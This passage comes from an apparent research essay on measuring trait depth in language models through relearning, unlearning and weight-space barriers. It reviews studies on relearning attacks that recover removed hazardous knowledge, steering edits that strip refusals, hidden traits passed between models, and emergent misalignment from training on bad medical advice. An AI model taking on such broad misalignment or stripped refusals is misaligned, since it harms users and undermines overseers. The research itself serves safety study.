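Mandal and Gottwald interpret the low scores for digits as a sign of successful forgetting. But a model that had only forgotten the digit should score about 1. A score of 0.270 suggests that unlearning also made the digit harder to learn. Something similar could easily happen with traits, because developers usually remove a trait by training its opposite. A model trained extensively on long-winded answers may be slower to become terse than one that was never terse. Its savings would then be negative, even if some trace of its old terseness remained.

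### Damaged models

A model can also fail to relearn because unlearning has broken it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tested 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each unlearned with a different method, on questions about hazardous biology and computer security. Each version received the same small amount of relearning.

| Effect of unlearning | Accuracy regained, in percentage points |
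|---|---|
| Hardly changed the model | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed it without destroying it | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Damaged it broadly | 0 to 1.2 |

Low recovery alone does not show that knowledge was securely removed. The models in the first row had hardly changed, so they had no lost knowledge to regain. Apart from these, the badly damaged models recovered least, but their perplexity on ordinary text had risen by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Similarly, in Mandal and Gottwald's digit experiment, gradient ascent, which simply raises the loss on the unwanted data, gave a relearning score of exactly 0, but the model's images had become unrecognizable.

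If harsh training removes a model's terseness and also damages its ability to learn from examples, terseness will be slow to return, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the trait was shallow. Loss of plasticity could cause a milder version of this error without any visible damage.

### Equal forgetting, unequal return

Savings can also differ a lot between models that lost the same knowledge and now perform equally badly. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 57.6% of a set of computer-security questions correctly before unlearning. The models were retrained on 80% of the material and tested on the other 20%, with the two parts chosen to share as little information as possible. Any recovery on the 20% therefore had to come mostly from what the model still contained.

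| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with two additions, CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The first model regained about 94% of what it had lost, and the second about 18%. Both started as the same Llama but had the knowledge removed in different ways, so the strength of the original knowledge can't explain the difference. Damage doesn't explain it either, because the second model scored 64.7% on a test of general knowledge, almost the same as the original model's 65.1%.

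Xiao and colleagues trace this to the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activations along those. In a simplified model of training, they derive the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction k:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

Here σ_k² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then when relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second. CIR and MCU both shift unlearning away from the dominant directions, which makes the unlearning harder to reverse.

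This makes savings an unreliable way to rank traits by depth. If a developer removes terseness by changing dominant directions and flattery by changing minor ones, terseness will return sooner even if the model originally held both traits equally strongly.

### Predicting recovery from inside the model

Relearning tests take time, so it would be useful to predict their results from a model's activations. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tried this on 398 public models that had undergone unlearning meant to remove facts about a set of invented authors. Because these authors don't exist, a model trained without those facts is sure not to know them, which makes it an unusually clean baseline.

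J-Access uses only questions that a model answers without mentioning the forgotten author's name. It translates activations from the middle and later layers into the words they make more likely, and checks whether the name is among the top ten. A score of 1 means the name appears as often as in the original model, and 0 means it appears as often as in a model that never learned the facts. The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above the untaught model.

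Song and colleagues then retrained a selection of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. Models with higher J-Access scores recovered in fewer steps, with a rank correlation of −0.70. Higher scores also went with a larger gain in recovered facts over the untaught model after the same training, but that correlation was only 0.35. It was 0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, which are the ones a developer would most need a warning about.

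J-Access could not predict which facts would return. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.56 at telling the facts that came back from those that didn't, and 0.50 when the researchers fixed in advance whether a high or a low score would count as a sign of recovery. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route the model uses to retrieve many facts, and that retraining on a few of them reopens it for the rest, though they did not test this explanation directly. If they are right, fast recovery of a fact reflects the condition of the shared route more than how firmly the model had stored it.

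A low internal reading can also be misleading if the model was trained to produce it. When the researchers added a penalty on J-Access to the unlearning objective, J-Access fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after retraining rose from 28.3% to 38.7%.

### A trait passed from model to model

There is less evidence about traits, and most of it is about whether a trait persists rather than how fast it can be relearned. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, a preference for owls persisted through ten generations of models. The researchers trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any output that contained words. They then trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the remaining numbers, and repeated the process with each new copy.

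The first model mentioned owls in all its answers to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation trained on numbers, and to 21.1% by the tenth. Between those two generations, the probe reading from the models' activations fell less, from about 75% of the first model's value to about 58%. The original Qwen didn't mention owls in any of 300 answers.

The trait could also be present inside a model that showed no sign of it. All the models had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. When the researchers left this prompt empty, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but the probe still registered 26% to 29% of the first model's value. The researchers then took the average difference in activations between a tenth-generation model and the original Qwen, and added it to the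 original's activations as it wrote. With the system prompt still empty, the original mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. It mentioned none when the difference came from a control model whose line had started without the preference.

This is good evidence of a hidden remnant, but it doesn't measure savings, because nobody retrained the tenth-generation models to prefer owls. The experiment also provides little evidence about how well a trait survives inside one model, because every generation started from a fresh copy of Qwen. Each model learned the preference again, usually more weakly, from the numbers its predecessor generated. The results come from one harmless trait and three lines of models. The researchers chose two of those lines because most of the output from each line's first model passed the filter.

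A relearning test would be easy to add. A tenth-generation model would have a head start with the default prompt, since it already mentions owls a fifth of the time. But it mentions them no more often than the original Qwen when the prompt is empty. If it still needed fewer owl examples than the original to learn the preference under an empty prompt, a hidden remnant of the trait would be the likely reason.

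### Behavior that returns after steering

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* comes closer to a relearning test. The researchers edited five models to refuse less, and separate copies to answer more briefly. They then trained the edited models with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The table shows averages over the five models.

| | Before the edit | After the edit | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
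|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Answer length when asked to be brief, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

Fine-tuning restored most of the lost refusal but only a little of the lost length. This difference may reflect the training data rather than how deeply each trait was embedded, because about 1 in 1,000 of the fine-tuning examples contained a refusal, while few encouraged long answers. Refusal hardly recovered in the reinforcement learning runs, where the reward model gave low scores to harmful answers but the models saw no examples of refusals. The two kinds of training differed in other ways too, so their results can't be compared directly.

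Models with the same training varied a lot, and the data can't fully explain why. After fine-tuning, the three Llama models gave answers as short as before or shorter, while SOLAR-10.7B went from 72 tokens back up to 128, slightly above its original length. Refusal rates ranged from 45% in one Llama model to 86% in Qwen3-14B. The researchers suggest that architecture, pretraining or the original behavior could be responsible.

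So few refusals were needed to bring the behavior back that it suggests savings, since all five models had learned to refuse before the edit. The study can't confirm this because it didn't use the same data to fine-tune a model that had never learned to refuse. The unedited models' refusal rates hardly changed after fine-tuning, but four of the five already refused at least 96% of harmful requests, so their rates had almost no room to rise.

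Even if these are savings, the regained behavior may not work the same way as the original. Fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the edit in every run, so the models had apparently started refusing through some other mechanism. The study doesn't establish whether that mechanism already existed or fine-tuning built it. Savings measure how much easier it is to regain a behavior, and the same amount could come from an old mechanism that partly survived or from related abilities that make a new one easy to build.

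### Relearning both behaviors

To compare two opposed traits, an experimenter needs to measure savings for both. Suppose a model that was never terse needs 100 examples to become terse, and one that was terse and lost the habit needs 40. Terseness then has savings of 60%. If long-windedness takes 400 examples to learn and 160 to relearn, its savings are also 60%. Long-windedness takes four times as many examples as terseness both to learn and to relearn, so neither trait has left a larger remnant. If relearning long-windedness took 320 examples, its savings would be only 20%, and terseness would have left the larger remnant.

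Even that result would show only that terseness survived removal better, not that the model had originally favored it. This conclusion would also hold only if the experimenter had removed both traits equally thoroughly and by similar means.

Crossed experiments can involve relearning unintentionally. If the original model is mostly terse, training the long-winded copy to be terse restores an old behavior, while training the terse copy to be long-winded mostly teaches a new one. The return to terseness could be faster because of savings, and rebound after alignment training may have the same cause. A quick return counts as depth in one sense, but even a weak habit could produce it if the model had that habit first.

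## What can distances and paths between trained weights add?

Most of the measures so far record how a model behaves during or after training. A trained model is also a point in weight space, which has one coordinate for every weight. An experimenter can measure the distance between a terse copy and a long-winded copy, and how the loss changes along a path between them. These measurements can suggest whether the two copies produce their behavior by different means. But the usual ones are the same in both directions, so they can't show which behavior is more deeply embedded.

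### Distances and barriers

The straight line between two sets of weights, θ_A and θ_B, consists of the mixtures

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

with α running from 0 to 1. At α = 0.25, every weight is three quarters of its value in A plus a quarter of its value in B. Each mixture is a network that can be run and tested, and it may be much worse than either of the models it came from. The loss barrier measures how much worse:

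barrier = max over α of L(θ(α)) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

Two models have linear mode connectivity if this barrier is close to zero. The definition in *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both models have about the same loss. That is a problem for opposed traits, because a terse model and a long-winded one have very different losses on terse answers. An experimenter could measure loss on neutral text instead, as in the first row of this invented example.

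| Loss on | α = 0 (terse model) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | α = 1 (long-winded model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Terse answers | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Long-winded answers | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

On general text, the loss along the path peaks at 2.6 and the two models average 2.05, so the barrier is 0.55. Swapping the models reverses the order of the columns but changes neither the barrier nor the straight-line distance ‖θ_A − θ_B‖. The loss climbs 0.6 from the terse model and 0.5 from the long-winded one. Both climbs end at the same peak, so the 0.1 difference is just the difference between the two models' own losses, and we can't learn anything about the path from it.

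A real difference between the directions can appear only if each climb uses the loss on the behavior the model is moving toward:

climb(A → B) = max over α of L_B(θ(α)) − L_B(θ_A)

Along the path from the terse model to the long-winded one, the loss on long-winded answers rises from 1.5 to 1.9 before it falls, a climb of 0.4. In the other direction, the loss on terse answers falls from 1.8 to 0.2 without rising first, so the climb is zero. Comparing climbs has an advantage over comparing final losses because each climb subtracts two losses on the same data, which cancels the entropy floor. Rescaling one of the losses would still change the result.

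Gradient descent can curve around a region of high loss, so training may not have to pass through the 0.4 rise in loss on the straight line. The rise shows only that training can't follow that line directly.

Distance and barriers also depend on how a network happens to store what it computes. For example, the attention heads in a language model, which select the earlier tokens to use, multiply "query" weights by "key" weights. Doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights leaves the model's answers unchanged but moves it to a different point in weight space. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) searched for changes like this that would align independently trained models. After these changes, barriers between language models with 160 million parameters almost disappeared, and those between models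 with billions of parameters became small.

This matters less for copies of a single model. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear connectivity typically requires either such an alignment or shared early training. The copies in a crossed design share all of their pretraining, so an experimenter can reasonably compare their weights without aligning them first.

### Networks that solve a task in different ways

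Barriers became a standard tool through work on image classifiers. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, partly trained a network, made two copies, and finished training each copy with different random data orders and image alterations. They then tested 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the two copies' final weights. When they made the copies before any training, the worst mixtures of all but the smallest network did no better than guessing. They counted the barrier as gone once it was less than 2 percentage points of extra error, which required copying after 3% of training for a small network on CIFAR-10 and after 20% for a larger one on a much bigger set of photographs.

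Copies of a pretrained language model share nearly all of their training before they separate, so these results would suggest that no barrier lies between them. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found exceptions among copies of BERT that differed only in the order of the fine-tuning data and the random starting weights of the final classifier. In one task, the copies had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some relied on a shortcut and answered yes for almost any pair of sentences with the same words, such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat".

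Juneja and colleagues compared the five copies that relied on this shortcut most with the five that relied on it least. Mixing two copies from the same group generally kept the loss on ordinary sentences low, while mixing copies from different groups tended to raise it. They found similar clusters in a task about paraphrased questions. A copy's cluster predicted its use of the shortcut much better than its sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises around the copy. The width of a valley may therefore be a poor measure of how firmly a model holds a strategy.

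The clusters also affected later training. As fine-tuning on the paraphrase task continued, shortcut copies near the edge of their cluster drifted toward the other cluster, while copies near the center of either cluster moved closer to its center. A barrier has the same height from either side, so its height gives no reason to expect drift toward the better strategy.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) made the link between barriers and strategies more exact. They count two networks as using the same mechanism if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. To create different mechanisms, they added to photographs a small box whose position revealed the correct label. Networks trained with the box relied on it, while networks trained without it relied on the picture. They found no straight low-loss path between the two kinds of network, even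 after reordering neurons to align them, but easily found curved ones.

They conjecture that two networks must use different mechanisms if they are not linearly connected, even after accounting for different ways of storing the same function. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones. They don't claim the reverse, so two networks with different mechanisms could still be linearly connected.

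Fine-tuning did not always change the mechanism. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on images, 60% of which had the box, and then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without the box. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, which deliberately creates a barrier between the old and new weights.

| Test images | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning that creates a barrier |
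|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position that matches the label | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Matching box on an unrelated picture | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The two networks perform almost the same on images without a box, but the one with ordinary fine-tuning still followed the box whenever there was one. Both the barrier and another part of the method, which trains the network to represent images with and without boxes similarly, contributed to the other network's success.

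Jha and colleagues' small networks similarly changed their answers only where the shortcut was missing. In a crossed experiment, a terse copy could meet the criterion for long answers in this way, and would then return to terseness quickly. In Lubana and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning at a high learning rate produced both a barrier and a new mechanism, while lower rates usually produced neither.

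### Barriers and basins in recent language models

Recent results suggest that barriers between a language model and its fine-tuned versions are often small or absent. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) reports an average score across six benchmarks of 0.4141 for a small base model and 0.4137 for its fine-tuned version. Four mixtures of their weights scored between 0.4133 and 0.4150. These are benchmark scores rather than losses, and the differences are too small to mean much, but none of the mixtures showed a collapse like the one Frankle and colleagues saw.

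*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) offers a closer parallel to terseness and long-windedness. It mixes an "Instruct" model, which answers directly, with a "Thinking" model, which reasons at length before it answers. The paper argues that the mixtures are well-behaved because no significant barrier separates the two original models. If so, two quite different habits can lie in one connected region, and the lack of a barrier is not evidence that either habit is shallow.

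Other work measures the region around a single model. Bach and colleagues describe earlier research on the "safety basin", the set of nearby weights at which an aligned model remains safe. Models with larger basins needed more harmful training data before their alignment broke. This links geometry directly to learnability, but only for training that makes a safe model unsafe. Safety stayed flat inside the basin and collapsed at its edge, whereas fine-tuning usually erodes capabilities gradually. A model near the edge could therefore look as safe as one at the center but need much less training to become unsafe.

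The size of a basin depends on the direction in which the weights move. *AsFT* (2025) reports that an aligned Llama 2 7B model stayed safe when its weights moved far along the line joining it to its unaligned version, but quickly lost its safety when they moved in the direction of fine-tuning on harmful data. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly finds that models tolerate movement in most directions, but that a small step in the worst direction can destroy all their capabilities. A single figure for a basin's size could therefore overstate how well a trait would resist training aimed at removing it.

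Safety mechanisms may also survive fine-tuning, like the mechanism Lubana and colleagues studied. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared the loss surface around Llama 3 8B Instruct before and after fine-tuning on an ordinary task. Its shape changed by 1.46% for harmful content and by 20.37% for general data. The paper presents this as evidence that the safety mechanisms survived. That fits Guo and colleagues' finding that harmless training leaves a model able to recognize harmful requests even when it stops refusing them. But a similar loss surface is only indirect evidence of a mechanism, and one model is weak support for a general claim.

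Suppose an experimenter finds a barrier between a terse copy and a long-winded copy of one model, and rules out that the two merely store the same function differently. The barrier would then be fair evidence that the copies work differently inside, and that the second leg of a crossed experiment did more than adjust a shared mechanism. It would not show which trait is deeper, since the barrier is a property of the pair, or that switching is slow, since curved paths may lead around it. And if the terse copy had trained at a higher learning rate, the barrier might be due more to that setting than to terseness.

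### Two ways to fit one dataset

The most informative use of trained weights is to compare two solutions that fit the same dataset, rather than solutions to opposite datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways a model can learn to give bad medical advice. It can become misaligned in general, or it can give bad advice only on medical questions and behave normally otherwise. Both solutions fit the same answers to the same questions, so answer length, entropy floor and difficulty can't favor one over the other.

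Without added constraints, the model learned the general solution. A research update on the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

The researchers first tried to prevent this by adding good advice from other fields to the training data, a form of inoculation. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. General misalignment fell to zero only when they reduced the bad advice to a twelfth of the data, and that model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. No mixture they tried taught the narrow behavior well.

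They succeeded by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy on bad medical advice + λ · KL on other advice

GPT-4o rewrote the medical examples for another field, such as finance, while keeping their structure. The researchers then computed the KL divergence from the original chat model on the rewritten examples. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

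With a smaller λ, a model could appear narrow when it wasn't. It gave no misaligned answers at first, but it became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning. Training had taught it the general solution, but too weakly to show in its answers. Soligo and colleagues therefore used only models that stayed narrow under this scaling.

They trained narrow and general versions of three kinds of adapter, all at layer 24 of the model's 48: a steering vector added to the activations, a rank-1 LoRA adapter, and a rank-32 LoRA adapter. They then compared each pair in two ways.

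Efficiency is how low a loss the adapter reaches for a given parameter norm, the overall size of its weights. Soligo and colleagues measured it by multiplying each trained adapter by a range of factors and recording the loss on the medical training data at each size. The narrow adapters typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than that of the general adapters. The general solution therefore fits the data better and lies closer to the starting model. It should also be faster to learn, given the bound that links learning speed to parameter distance, but Soligo and colleagues did not measure speed.

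Stability is how well the adapter withstands random changes. The researchers replaced each set of weights x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is random noise at right angles to x. At ε = 0.1, for example, the adapter keeps 99.5% of its original component and gains a tenth as much noise. As ε grew, the loss on the training data rose faster for the narrow solution in all three kinds of adapter. Stability is a different property from speed, and the two can even conflict, since a steeper loss can be quicker to descend.

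The last test comes closest to a crossed design. The researchers started from narrow models, removed the KL penalty and continued training on the same medical data. Both the steering vectors and the LoRA adapters moved to the general solution. Adding the penalty to a general model eventually made it narrow, so only the change to general misalignment happened without the penalty. The two directions used the same dataset but different objectives, so comparing the number of steps each took would not be fair.

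### Why the general solution fits better

General misalignment also reaches a lower loss, even though all the training questions are medical and a model that misbehaves only on medical questions should be able to fit them just as well. When a reader of the research update raised this, Turner hypothesized that the narrow model needs something like a gate to detect whether a question is medical, and that the general model avoids the gate's errors because it doesn't need one.

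Cross-entropy penalizes the gate's mistakes heavily. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. The narrow model gives it 0.9 on nine questions out of ten, but on the tenth its gate stays closed and the probability is 0.01. Its average probability is slightly higher, at 0.811, but its average loss is 0.56, mostly from that one question.

Another reader objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions. A third pointed out that the gate can raise the loss without failing outright. A question about jaw pain, for example, could be medical or dental. If a model assigns a 95% probability to it being medical and multiplies the probability of the bad answer by 0.95, its loss on the question rises by about 0.05. These accounts are plausible, but the researchers had not yet tested them.

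A simpler objection is that the gap in loss could come partly from the method. The researchers forced the narrow solution with a penalty, and any extra term in the loss tends to worsen the fit to the original data. The result after they removed the penalty is harder to explain this way. Training could then have reduced the loss by improving the narrow solution, but it led to the general one.

Changing the training schedule did not reveal a better narrow solution either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules. No run had clearly better general behavior than another at a similar or lower training loss. The runs may all have reached the same minimum, or they may have reached different minima that produce the same broad misalignment. Measuring the loss barriers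 between the runs could help to distinguish these possibilities. A reader asked whether a barrier separates the narrow and general solutions, and Soligo replied that plots of "loss tunnels" might follow.

The preference for general misalignment probably comes from pretraining, but the evidence is weaker. For a given parameter norm, the general solution changed the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one did. It also moved the model about twice as far from the original chat model's predictions, even on medical questions. This suggests that pretraining leaves the model with a concept of general misalignment that a small change in the weights can activate. In a talk on the work, Soligo and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that their metrics lack strong theoretical grounding, that they had not tested whether the metrics predict how a model will generalize, and that they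 had run no pretraining experiments.

They also found that training models on insecure code, bad medical advice or extreme sports shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, which supports the idea of a single shared concept. Rao and colleagues, however, conclude that there is only limited evidence for a stable internal signature of emergent misalignment.

Even if the concept is real, the comparison ranks general misalignment above narrow misalignment but doesn't show how either compares with good behavior. General misalignment could be the easiest way for a model to fit bad medical advice and still be easy to train away, as it was in Askin and colleagues' experiments.

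## What would a fair test look like?

The experiment on bad medical advice avoided most data problems because both solutions had to fit the same answers. Two opposed behaviors need different answers, so an experimenter has to keep the two sets as similar as possible apart from the behavior. Terse and long-winded answers are a poor pair because they can't be matched for length. Formal and casual answers are easier to match. Suppose a developer suspects that a model, M, has learned a strong preference for formal answers (A) over casual ones (B).

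### The data

An outside language model answers each of several thousand prompts twice, once formally and once casually. The experimenter keeps 2,500 pairs in which both answers make the same points in the same format with nearly the same number of tokens, and sets 500 of those pairs aside for testing. A judge model checks that the formal answers are as clearly formal as the casual ones are casual.

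Predictability is harder to match. The experimenter can estimate each set's entropy floor from the writer's own log-probabilities and drop pairs until the two floors agree. Matching the answers on M's starting loss instead would be a mistake. If M prefers formal writing, formal answers will have a lower loss for that reason, and matching would remove the effect the experimenter wants to measure.

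In Ji and colleagues' crossed experiment, the models wrote each other's training data. The copies of M should not do this, because if the formal and casual copies taught each other, one could learn faster because it had a better teacher. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, studied how a student model picks up a preference, such as one for bears, from a teacher whose training signal never openly mentions it. Swapping the two roles could greatly change how much of the preference was passed on, even between models of the same size and architecture. Pythia-160M, a small open model, passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little from any of them.

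### The training runs

1. Train one copy of M on formal answers and another on casual ones, with the same prompts in the same order. These two runs are the common-start design.
2. Save each copy after 200 examples, then let the original runs continue. The 200 examples are the matched dose, which keeps the prior in the comparison where a matched criterion can cancel it. A small dose is best because the prior's effect fades during a long first leg.
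3. Train the saved formal copy on casual answers and the saved casual copy on formal ones, using new prompts and a fresh optimizer. This is the crossed design.
4. Train further copies of both saved models on answers with no marked tone, to measure how far the behavior drifts without any push toward A or B.
5. Repeat everything with several learning rates and random seeds.

During each run, the experimenter measures the behavior on the 500 held-out prompts after every ten examples. A sensitive measure is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two prepared answers:

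score = average of [log p(formal answer | prompt) − log p(casual answer | prompt)]

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses a similar measure. It tracks the log-probabilities of ten fixed responses while a model trains on Spanish answers in capital letters. Each fixed response has only one of these two traits, so the curves show which trait the model is learning. For a trait that shows in the first word, such as a favorite animal, *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* adds up the probabilities of every spelling of that word and averages the total over 50 prompts. Both measures avoid the random noise of sampling. But a model can give a prepared answer a higher probability and still not write that way when sampled, so the experimenter should also sample answers and have a judge classify them.

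The experimenter chooses the thresholds before seeing any curves. Even odds is a sensible main threshold, because stricter ones reveal less about the prior. A 90% threshold can serve as a check. If M starts past the threshold for A, the common-start ratio is meaningless, and the starting log-odds are more informative.

Testing at a single learning rate can give misleading results. Earlier work suggested that models pick up hidden preferences only with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, but Tang and colleagues found that plain stochastic gradient descent also works if the learning rate is much higher. The experimenter should therefore use the same range of rates in both directions and report the result at each one.

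The random seed matters because small random differences early in fine-tuning can have lasting effects. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) disturbed fine-tuning runs at different moments and found that earlier disturbances led to larger loss barriers between the resulting models. Longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable, so results may vary more across seeds for a finished model than for an early checkpoint.

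### Subtracting a control

One behavior can be harder to learn than another even when the two are carefully matched. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports a synthetic task in which a network learns to map items to their partners or partners back to items. One direction took 1.7 to 4.4 times as long to learn, even though it was the unambiguous one. The paper attributes the gap to the task itself, since the network had to memorize every pair separately in the slower direction but could reuse structure shared between items in the other. Each condition used only one seed, but the result suggests that one behavior can take four times as long to learn without any learned preference against it.

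The remedy is to run the whole test again on a control model, C, that lacks the suspected prior, and subtract. If n(A→B) is the number of examples needed to get from A to B,

adjusted log ratio = log₂[n_M(A→B) / n_M(B→A)] − log₂[n_C(A→B) / n_C(B→A)]

Suppose M needs 400 examples to go from formal to casual and 100 to go back, while the control needs 200 and 100.

| | Formal to casual | Casual to formal | Ratio | log₂ of ratio |
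|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of interest | 400 | 100 | 4 | 2 |
| Control | 200 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Adjusted | | | 2 | 1 |

The raw ratio of 4 falls to an adjusted ratio of 2. On the log scale, half of the asymmetry also appears in a model without the prior, so that half probably comes from the data or the behaviors themselves. For the common-start runs, the experimenter uses the same formula with the number of examples each model needs to reach B and A.

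In the ideal theory, the difference between the two directions is a better measure than the ratio, but that holds for bits, and an experimenter counts examples. A difference in examples also depends on learning speed: if the control learned everything half as fast as M, its difference would double while its ratio stayed the same. In the toy model of accumulating evidence, suppose the original model favors A by 4 bits, each example of A is worth 1 bit, each example of B is worth 0.5, and the dose is 30 examples. The two directions take 80 and 17 examples, a ratio of 4.7. A control with no prior takes 72 and 21, a ratio of 3.4. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an adjusted ratio of 1.4, close to the 1.5 that the same prior produces when both kinds of example are worth 0.5 bits. The control therefore removes most of the effect of unequal data. The adjusted ratio still depends on the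 dose and does not measure the prior in bits, so the experimenter should publish all four counts.

The adjusted ratio also combines the noise of four counts. If each count typically varies by 20% between seeds, a ratio based on one run of each kind is uncertain by a factor of about 1.4, so an adjusted ratio of 2 would be weak evidence. Five seeds reduce this factor to about 1.2. With five seeds, three learning rates and two models, the four main runs become 120, so the full test is most practical with small models.

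### Choosing the control, and what it leaves in

An earlier checkpoint of the same model is the easiest control to obtain, but it may already have the prior. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, for activation directions that correspond to traits. The search found usable directions within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. The effect of the "evil" direction leveled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining, so a checkpoint halfway through could be a reasonable control for humor but a doubtful one for evil. A model can represent a trait without favoring it, though, so the experimenter should also measure the control's starting log-odds.

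If the control has half of the prior, the subtraction removes that half. Strictly speaking, the adjusted ratio compares M's preference with the control's.

Checkpoints also differ in how well they learn. Tang and colleagues had checkpoints of small Pythia models teach one another an animal preference through number sequences. The product of a teacher factor and a student factor, corrected for how close the checkpoints were, explained about 95% to 98% of the variation in how much preference transferred. If the student factor applied equally to both behaviors in the present test, the log ratio would cancel it. But a checkpoint's relative ability sometimes depended on the trait, and a control that was slow to learn casual writing but not formal writing would distort the result. The problem may be smaller with openly formal and casual examples, because checkpoints in the same study that learned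 little from numbers could still acquire a near-perfect preference when trained on it directly.

Other work gives more reasons to expect differences between checkpoints. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that extra pretraining can make later fine-tuning less effective. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), nine models pretrained with different settings were each fine-tuned on six reasoning datasets. Stronger weight decay in pretraining led to better fine-tuned performance at every learning rate, and the best pretrained model did not always do best after fine-tuning.

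A better control is a twin of M with the same size, amount of training and settings, but with formal and casual writing balanced in its training data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows how strict such a comparison can be. It post-trains an OLMo 2 model that was trained on certain documents, and a control, on the same data in the same order, with the same settings and seeds. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, 90% of the measured difference between the two models remained.

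Pretraining a full twin is expensive. A compromise is to take an early checkpoint and continue training two copies, one on the original data and one on a balanced version. The first copy then replaces M, so the test measures only what the later training added.

Even comparing a model with its twin can't isolate preference, because balancing the data changes the model's knowledge as well as its preferences. A twin trained on more casual writing may learn to produce it faster because it has already learned more of the vocabulary. To check this, the experimenter could train both models on a third style that neither has seen much of and compare how quickly they learn it.

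### Calibration with installed traits

The best way to validate the adjusted ratio is to try it on traits of known strength. The experimenter trains copies of one model to prefer formal answers, using 0, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples, and trains other copies to prefer casual answers. Someone who doesn't know how many examples each copy received then runs the full test on every copy. The adjusted ratio should rise with the number of examples, point toward the behavior the copy was trained on, and stay near 1 for the copy that received none.

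Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Behavioral Couplings* that an installed trait can be invisible before the test. They wrote 1,000 documents about each of three fictional characters, each with two linked behaviors. Ducky, for example, explains science like a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. They trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on these documents mixed with ordinary web text.

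| Training | How often the untrained partner behavior appeared |
|---|---|
| Documents only | 0% |
| 1,000 examples of one behavior only | 0% |
| Documents, then 1,000 examples of one behavior | 23% to 93% |

After the document training, sampled answers would have looked unchanged. When Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen on similar behaviors that the documents did not describe, such as a love of cats instead of owls, the partner behavior appeared in at most 10% of answers. These models would be a demanding test of asymmetric learnability, because the installed trait barely shows in the starting log-odds.

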